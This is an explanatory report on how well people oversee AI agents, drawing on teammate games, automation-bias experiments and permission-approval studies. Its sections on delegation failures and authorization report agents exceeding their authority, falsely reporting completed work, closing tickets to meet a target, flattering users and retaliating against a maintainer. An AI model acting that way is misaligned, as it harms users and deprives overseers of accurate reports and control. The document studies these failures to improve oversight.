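A human-AI team can score well without the human understanding the AI. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but never their own. They can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about a card's colour or number, so they must keep working out why their partner gave a particular hint. Twenty-nine people played three games with each of two agents, without knowing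 which was which. One agent, SmartBot, followed rules written by a programmer. The other, Other-Play, had learned by trial and error, with a training method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable, and felt that they and SmartBot understood each other better. One participant scored 57 points in total with Other-Play and only 28 with SmartBot, and still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Experienced players criticised Other-Play most harshly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and a partner with strange conventions makes that knowledge useless. For example, some versions of Other-Play use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which no human would guess.

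*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger follow-up with 241 people, again found that the final score was a poor predictor of which agents people liked. Other measures, such as how varied an agent's actions were, predicted their preferences better.

Preferring a teammate isn't the same as overseeing one, but the 2021 experiment suggests that people may report that supervising an agent is easy because they have stopped trying to understand it. Participants disagreed about which agent demanded more mental effort, and their comments showed that those who put little effort into working with Other-Play had often given up. One player remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is", after the agent ignored several hints.

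The third experiment put an automated player into teams that already had their own routines. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), teams of two played a one-minute Nintendo Switch game in which they collected ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. According to *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Kogut, 110 teams each played 12 rounds. After the sixth round, the researchers replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in automated player.

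When each played alone, the automated player collected 7.5 ingredients a round and people averaged 6.4. Yet in the first round after it replaced one of the two people on a team, those teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that kept both people. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared by the last. According to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*, people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more. Weaker players were affected most, while teams of highly skilled players did slightly better with the automated partner. The all-human team sharing the screen also got worse at first, although its members hadn't changed.

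That last result suggests that an unfamiliar agent can disrupt people who never chose to work with it. It is less clear that automation was the cause. The comparison teams kept their original members, so a new human partner might have caused a similar dip. When the interviewer raised this, Kogut pointed to the effect on the neighbouring team, but a clumsy human newcomer could have got in the neighbours' way too. The quick recovery also suggests that people were simply getting used to a new teammate.

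In the surveys, 84% of participants preferred their human teammates, and Kogut links the automated player to lower motivation, effort and trust. That dislike may not carry over to agents that can hold a conversation. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with generative AI, people reported more positive emotions when they worked with the AI.

### What users of LLM agents did not expect

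In the games, players immediately and visibly lost points when they guessed wrong about a partner. Users of LLM agents often learn of a wrong guess much later, if at all. Mittal and colleagues studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task differently than its user expected. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the work.

Researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. They read samples and identified 23 types of failure in seven groups, using a language model to suggest categories they had missed. A language model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 instances. A check against human readers showed that the model was usually right when it reported a failure (a precision of 0.95) but missed about a third of the failures.

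| Group of failures | Share of instances | Example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources, or stopping too early | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Departing from instructions or an agreed plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent did something else |
| Misreporting its actions, tools or surroundings | 17.3% | The agent reported updating 15 files but had missed one |
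| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Asked only for advice, the agent began rewriting the text |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | The agent agreed eagerly with all feedback |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | The agent gave out customers' names and reservation times |
| Meeting the target but missing the purpose | 1.9% | The agent closed support tickets before customers confirmed a fix |

The largest category of reports, at 15.4%, described agents that kept running without making progress. The share of reports about agents ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the period, while the share about time and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents have become better at following instructions and that users therefore give them larger jobs. If so, users may be able to predict an agent's response to a single instruction better than before, but have less idea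 what it will do over several hours.

These shares describe what people post about, which has almost no relation to what they experience. In the summer of 2026, the researchers surveyed 73 people who used agents frequently. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and these covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. With these prompts, all 23 categories had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

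A manager who asks staff what their agents get wrong will therefore hear about a small, unrepresentative sample of the failures. If the release team planned its checks around the failures its members could remember, it would probably miss others.

People also expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 categories). They rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking and falsely reporting a completed action as both severe and hard to notice. Users can easily spot flattery in an agent's replies, but they don't usually see which permissions it changed along the way. To find out, they can read its summary, which may be wrong, or a log that lists its actions in order without relating them to the user's request.

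The survey measured opinions about noticing failures, however, and did not test whether people would catch a planted one. People can also report only the failures they noticed, so a well-hidden type will seem rare even if it is common. Only 5 of 17 people had known an agent to bypass a security control, but others may have missed it when it happened. This bias may also help explain why people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it did, since the experienced group could rate only failures that had come to light.

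False reports are particularly damaging because they undermine both prediction and detection. A user who believes that a job is finished stops watching the agent and plans the next step around work that doesn't exist. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study in which researchers tried to make agents misbehave in a live laboratory system, found several cases where agents reported success but the state of the system contradicted their reports. The hijacked drone pilot also gave a false report when it denied its destination, but the researchers had written that lie for it.

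### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang and colleagues, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, directly measured one kind of surprise, in which an agent does more than its user authorised. They developed 44 documented cases of this into 286 tasks and wrote an "authorization contract", 𝒜 = (I, C, O), for each task. I is the user's instruction, C is the set of criteria for completing the task, and O is the set of actions that would exceed the user's permission. For example, an agent might have permission to look for a solution on a programming forum but not to post there from the user's account.

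The agents worked in a simulated environment that never blocked unauthorized actions, but they could always complete the task without taking any. The researchers tested four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents took at least one unauthorized action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. This out-of-authorization rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst.

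Zhang and colleagues claim too much when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what they authorised. They built the tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and added pressures that might make it happen again, so everyday requests may carry a much lower risk. The study could also understate the risk, because the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance and the tasks were short. An agent that works for hours has more opportunities to go too far.

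The comparisons within the study are more useful than the overall rate, because they contradict several things people would reasonably expect of a colleague:

- A colleague who thinks harder about a task should be less likely to overstep. The rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.
- People tend to take more care when a mistake could hurt someone. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% where it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.
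- A job done well suggests that the person doing it behaved well. Yet 19.1% of the runs that completed the task included an unauthorised action, almost exactly the overall rate.
- Hostile instructions hidden in the agent's materials ought to be more dangerous than the ordinary pressures of work. In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping, 23.5% against 17.6%.

Experience with one product may not help people predict how another will behave, even when both use the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and 19% in the third. If the release team moved its agent to a new coding tool but kept the model, the team's old expectations could be wrong.

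One visible sign of better behaviour was an agent consulting the user before completing the task. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they did this and in 21.6% when they did not. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the model, harness, effort and type of work. But the researchers did not randomly assign which runs included a question, so the tasks that prompted one may have been those where the limits were easier to see.

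To notice that an agent has overstepped, a person also has to know what it was allowed to do, and in a team some people know this better than others. Emily recognised the problem in her inbox because she had written the request herself. Suppose the release team's agent converts the customer records and then deletes the old ones without permission. The developer would know that she never asked for this, but the tester, who is more likely to come across the missing files, could easily assume that she had. Sometimes the first person to notice is outside the team. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent whose contribution to a software project was rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. He could tell that something had gone wrong without predicting the agent's behaviour or inspecting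 its logs, but he wasn't supervising it.

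## How people come to rely on a system that is usually right

After a few months without surprises from the agent, the release team would have good reason to check its work less. Suppose the tester takes ten minutes to compare the customer records before and after each job, and the agent loses records in one job out of 50. She then spends more than eight hours on checks for each error she finds. If a new model makes the same mistake in only one job out of 500, she spends about two working weeks per error, time she could use to test other things.

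Checking an agent's work takes the same effort every time, but when the agent is reliable, a check rarely finds a mistake. The person overseeing it therefore shifts her attention to work where it is more useful, even if she isn't lazy and doesn't think highly of the agent. When the agent does eventually lose records, its past reliability doesn't reduce the damage.

In a 2010 review of automation research, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished two ways such reliance goes wrong. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because other tasks compete for attention, as when a tester never looks at the record count. Automation bias means giving a system's advice too much weight in a decision, as when a tester sees that the count has fallen but dismisses it because the agent reported success. The two overlap, because people can look at contradictory information and not take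 it in.

### Missing what the aid does not announce

Vigilance fades even without automation, so an aid isn't necessarily to blame when its users miss something. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested whether the aid was to blame by giving the same events to people with and without one.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events.

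Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka describes it as 94% reliable on each count, so it was right on 88 events out of 100. The students knew that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always accurate. They could check the aid just by glancing at another part of the screen.

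| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Received none |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Neither boredom nor a difficult display can explain that difference. Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

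The aided students underestimated how reliable the aid was. On average, they thought that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Too much trust therefore does not easily explain why they followed two-thirds of the wrong instructions, which they could have checked with a glance. However, they gave these estimates after the flights, and someone can know that a system makes mistakes without keeping that in mind when it makes one.

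Trust probably still played some part. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed the aid improved their accuracy or felt they could off-load responsibility onto it (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66). Skitka writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the same report suggest the opposite, which is also more plausible. Students followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions if they thought it gave them more often (−0.44).

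Students with the aid watched the gauges less well, but they did no better at the joystick task and found the work just as difficult, so it is unclear where their attention went. In a later experiment, Skitka found that having a second crew member didn't solve the problem either.

### When a higher score is less safe

The aided students got about five more events right out of 100 than the unaided students, so a manager who saw only the total would buy the aid. They gave 11.18 more correct responses at the events where the aid was right, but about 6.19 fewer at the 12 events where it was wrong.

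Suppose that an error at one of the 88 routine events costs one unit, and an error at one of the other 12 costs k units. The average student's errors then cost:

Without the aid: 16.15 + 0.17k

With the aid: 4.97 + 6.36k

Total harm is the same with and without the aid when k is 11.18 ÷ 6.19, or about 1.8. If the errors people make when the aid fails are more than 1.8 times as harmful as routine ones, the aid does more harm than good. With k at 10, total harm rises from about 18 units without the aid to 69 with it.

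In the experiment, the 12 events were the same kinds as the rest, so k was effectively 1 and the aid was an improvement. In real work, k is probably often higher, because systems tend to fail on unusual cases and some of those failures are serious. The release team's agent might correct dozens of badly formatted phone numbers that the tester would have missed, but lose 200 customers, an error she would have caught. The team can't judge from an overall accuracy figure whether this is a good trade.

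### Whether a better system makes people careless

If people check a reliable system less, a better system could in principle lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea mathematically and then tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough, and an AI provides a score s between 0 and 1. The AI's precision is a, and when a is 1 the score contains no information. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is:

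P = s^(a−1) ÷ (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1))

A correct decision is worth 1. Checking the candidate always reveals the right answer but subtracts C, which is less than one half, from the recruiter's payoff. The recruiter checks only when P is between C and 1 − C, because only then is the chance of being wrong without checking greater than C.

Suppose a candidate has a score of 0.8 and the checking cost is 0.1. If the AI's precision is 2, P is 0.8, so the recruiter faces a 20% chance of error, checks, and gets the decision right. If the precision is 3, P is about 0.94, so she accepts the candidate without checking and is wrong about 6% of the time. For this candidate, the more precise AI leads to more errors. A perfect AI would eliminate these errors, so in the model decisions are worst at an intermediate level of precision.

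The recruiter's choice is sensible because the expected loss she accepts, 0.06, is smaller than the 0.1 she avoids by not checking. Such a choice becomes a problem for oversight when the person who would have to check doesn't bear the full loss from an error, as with the release team, whose members are not among the lost customers.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters worked with a nearly perfect AI, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters received feedback on the first 12 applications, and the main analysis covers the other 32.

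Recruiters followed the good AI's recommendations about 74% of the time and the bad AI's about 53% of the time. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 for those with the good AI and about 30 for those with the bad AI.

The evidence that recruiters did better with the bad AI than with the good one is weak, although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that they did and calls the results "clear and striking". Recruiters made the right decision for 72.3% of applicants without AI, 74.4% with the good AI and 75.4% with the bad AI, and the difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The bad AI had a clearer advantage on a second measure that also took account of how confident the recruiters were, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

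The evidence for the difference in time is much stronger, but "falling asleep" is a slightly misleading way to describe it. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the difference came from recruiters with the bad AI slowing down.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) concluded the opposite, that the recruiters should have intervened less. The good AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters reduced this to about 74%. He would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI knew it was right more than 99% of the time and still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, which supports his view. Collins also noted that the instructions described the good AI in warmer words and gave it a higher percentage, so it is impossible to know whether the recruiters were responding to the wording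 or the percentage.

Other research has found people making too little use of good advice. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers who could see an AI's very confident judgments did worse than the AI would have done alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

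Collins is right about the recruiters. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort reveals the truth, but recruiters working alone were wrong about more than a quarter of the applicants, so extra effort could help them only a little. The assumption fits the release team's tester better. She is probably worse than the agent at writing conversion scripts, but her record count would almost certainly reveal the loss. Human effort is most valuable when a person can make a check that is more reliable than the system's own work, and much less valuable when the person can only make a second guess.

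### Deferring with the evidence in view

Skitka's students had to look away from the aid to find out that it was wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) put the evidence directly in front of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating whether each answer was correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The suggested grade was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8) or too lenient (one answer was correct, so the fair grade was 2). The researchers randomly attributed it to a colleague or an AI, and each teacher then graded the exercise.

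In the harsh version, the teachers' grades were an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade when the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away when it came from an AI. The gap was 14% larger with the AI, or 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and location. In the lenient version, the average gaps were 1.94 points for a colleague and 1.82 for an AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

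The AI label therefore had a modest effect, and only when the suggested grade was too low. The suggested grade was three points off, and under both labels the teachers' own grades were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, which is more than the difference between the labels. Some teachers may have disagreed about what grade four correct answers out of five deserve, and no group graded the same exercise without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from deference.

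The paper attributes most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions and gave those ratings after choosing their grade.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied people who examined the evidence and still deferred to the AI. The researchers built CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions without help. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

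With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. By the same reasoning as for the flight task, the help would be a net loss only if abandoning a right answer did nearly five times as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. A failure to check can't explain this difference, because the physicians had already worked out an answer and then judged the sources. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which sources looked convincing, so difficult questions may have made physicians both misjudge the sources and doubt themselves.

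A software agent's true report that all the tests passed could mislead people in the same way. The release team's tests can't reveal the lost customers, so a tester who opens the results could become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Professionals with wrong advice from an LLM

People trained in the weaknesses of LLMs can still be misled by the models' mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did.

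Half of the physicians received the original recommendations. For the others, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

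These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice, so the effect on the other three was probably about twice as large. Because every physician had access to AI advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), accuracy fell when an AI gave misleading advice, from 51.0% to 43.9% among professionals on a dermatology task and from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts on an art task. In the art task, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (ρ = −0.42). Some of them may have ignored all its advice.

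*A large language model for complex cardiology care* offers more encouraging evidence. General cardiologists reported that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical LLM system, contained clinically significant hallucinations (made-up details), but cardiologists working with the system usually identified these and made fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, which a doctor with the records can easily spot. The 6.5% also includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. In the Pakistani trial, by contrast, the researchers wrote errors that were meant to matter. Together, the two trials suggest that professionals catch many of the mistakes an LLM makes in ordinary use but can still be misled by plausible, serious ones.

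### How a system gets a good record

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to give the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment could not measure how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

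People may come to trust LLMs even without a good early record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people repeatedly received advice from an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The results suggest that even consistently false advice can sway people unless they quickly learn the correct answer. In one experiment, participants trusted LLM advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A record of helpful advice also increased trust in the LLMs more than in the humans.

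People who supervise real systems often get no such feedback. A recruiter rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. When defects are silent, the feedback is also biased, because an error nobody notices counts as a success. If the release team's agent gets 94 jobs out of 100 right and the team notices two of the six errors, the agent appears to be 98% reliable. If the team then checks less because of that record, it will notice fewer errors, and the agent will appear even more reliable.

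## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one by one

The release team's tester has to decide for herself when a check is worth ten minutes. Many coding agents make that decision for the user by stopping before a risky action and waiting for permission. The agent does nothing until the user answers, so she can't overlook the request, but she can answer it without judging whether the action should go ahead.

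### What a prompt shows and what a "yes" allows

In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most shell commands, file changes and web requests, but not before it reads files in the project folder. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a typical prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself ("npm test"), and a notice that the command requires approval. The user can choose "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that form, "yes" with a switch to automatic review, or "no". For a shell command, "don't ask again" applies permanently within that project.

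An approval prompt shows the user a command, but by approving it the user allows everything the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses reports of agents damaging people's files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the script could contain anything. The release team's developer could likewise approve her agent's conversion script without learning that it drops customers.

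Even someone who understands the command may lack the facts to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

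### How approval becomes a habit

Suppose the agent asks the developer for permission 60 times in an afternoon, and every request is harmless. Reading each one for 20 seconds takes her 20 minutes in total and doesn't change any of her answers. Pressing "yes" gets the work moving again at once. The prompts also look alike, so she soon starts approving them on sight. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. Unlike a complacent operator, who doesn't look, a habituated user answers every request and may feel busy doing so.

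Mitchell and colleagues relate this to dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People use fast thinking for routine decisions and don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. The result is usually called approval fatigue, although the term seems to cover impatience as well as tiredness.

Many software practitioners say they don't read an agent's permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of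 a faster tool. Carelessness is probably more common than reported, since few people like to admit to it.

Records of what reviewers did are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

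Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these trends best. But the agents also received updates during the period, and better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's planted-command experiment avoids this ambiguity, because every tester should have refused the dangerous request. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also ran the commands through the check in its "auto mode", in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The check blocked 937 (89%).

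Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Some testers may have reached 50 prompts because they clicked quickly from the start.

About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, so habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from earlier work with coding agents. Others may not have understood the command, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment that contained nothing of theirs.

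In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests, and most of those requests are probably harmless. If the testers also rejected about 3% of harmless requests, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused safe commands.

### What the person added to the automated check

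According to Anthropic, the check blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 943 commands would have been stopped, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

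The gain is small partly because the testers refused so few commands, and partly because they were less likely to catch the ones that the check missed. They caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check caught (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands that the software missed were probably also the hardest for people to recognise as dangerous. The testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% therefore overstates what they would have added as a second safeguard.

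This calculation depends on which commands Anthropic chose, and the company doesn't report how many different ones it used. If it used only a few, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two of them, and the 5% would be weak evidence about other commands.

People doing real work also know what they meant, an advantage the testers lacked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an earlier test of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

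The user could have spotted that mistake without technical analysis, just as Emily knew what she had asked for in her inbox. The testers had no plans of their own for the project and could judge only whether a command looked dangerous. Some of the 52 actions were in the collection because an employee had refused them, so people do catch such actions at work. Anthropic itself called the switch to the automated check "arguably a regression" for users who carefully review every action.

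### Experiments with fewer prompts and more information

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the tester study. Two independent experiments from 2026 used different designs, and their participants refused far more often.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Thirty-four of them had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, described in plain-language prompts. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

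Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. One group of 20 saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another group of 20 also saw the exact action, the user's original instruction, the relevant history, and a statement of the combined effect.

| Experiment and type of prompt | Requests per person | Harmful or unauthorised requests per person | Share of those approved |
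|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | 1 | 86% |
| Yan, plain-language description | 18 | 7 | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 | 6 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, with instruction, history and effect | 12 | 6 | 24% |

The differences between the three experiments don't show which prompt is best. When every second or third request is bad, people are more wary than users of real agents usually are. The requests also differed in seriousness. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some participants may have been happy for the assistant to make the call.

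In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a fuller prompt approved far fewer unsafe requests than those who saw a less detailed one, and only slightly fewer safe requests (86% versus 92%). People are unlikely to tire after 12 requests, so fatigue can hardly explain why the group with the less detailed prompt approved more than half of the unsafe ones. A better explanation is that their prompt left out what they needed to know. The groups were small, however, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

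Better information also takes longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fuller prompt and 16 with the conventional one. At that pace, 100 requests a day would take someone 55 minutes instead of 27, which gives them more reason to start skimming.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model had already allowed eight of the harmless actions, so participants judged only ten. They approved 46% of the unauthorised actions, slightly more than the people who judged all 18. But an 18-action day is too short to show how people would respond to being spared hundreds of prompts.

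### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they haven't given up on supervising it. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before most of it exists, which leads users to consider what they care about, whether the agent is about to build the right thing. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts work they have already decided they want.

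A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. Asked why they had intervened in an agent's work, 65% of developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky command.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and see more prompts,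 though the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are all self-reported.

The contrast between plans and prompts is still weak evidence about oversight, because rejecting a plan isn't the same as detecting an error. A user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or would prefer a different design, and a ten-step plan gives her ten things to object to, while most single commands may deserve approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automated reviewer OpenAI built for its own coding agent approves about 99% of the requests it sees. An approval rate of 97% therefore need not come from boredom, since software doesn't get bored.

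A direct test would put the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, and count how many in each group refused it. The usage records can't replace this test because the plans and commands in them were not equally likely to contain something wrong.

### Manual approval in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

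These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in their experience or in the risks of their work. Comparing only flagged sessions could also mislead. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and 500 automatic sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful. The automatic sessions would look safer, at 2.4% against 6%, even though they included twice as many serious cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

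The tester study is much stronger evidence, despite Anthropic's commercial interest in the result. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that even considerable bias in the design might not explain it. But 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a developer would stop a command that threatened her own work. Simon Willison, a programmer commenting the next day, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant approval requests, but he noted that it would still have let 11% of the commands through.

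### Switching the questions off

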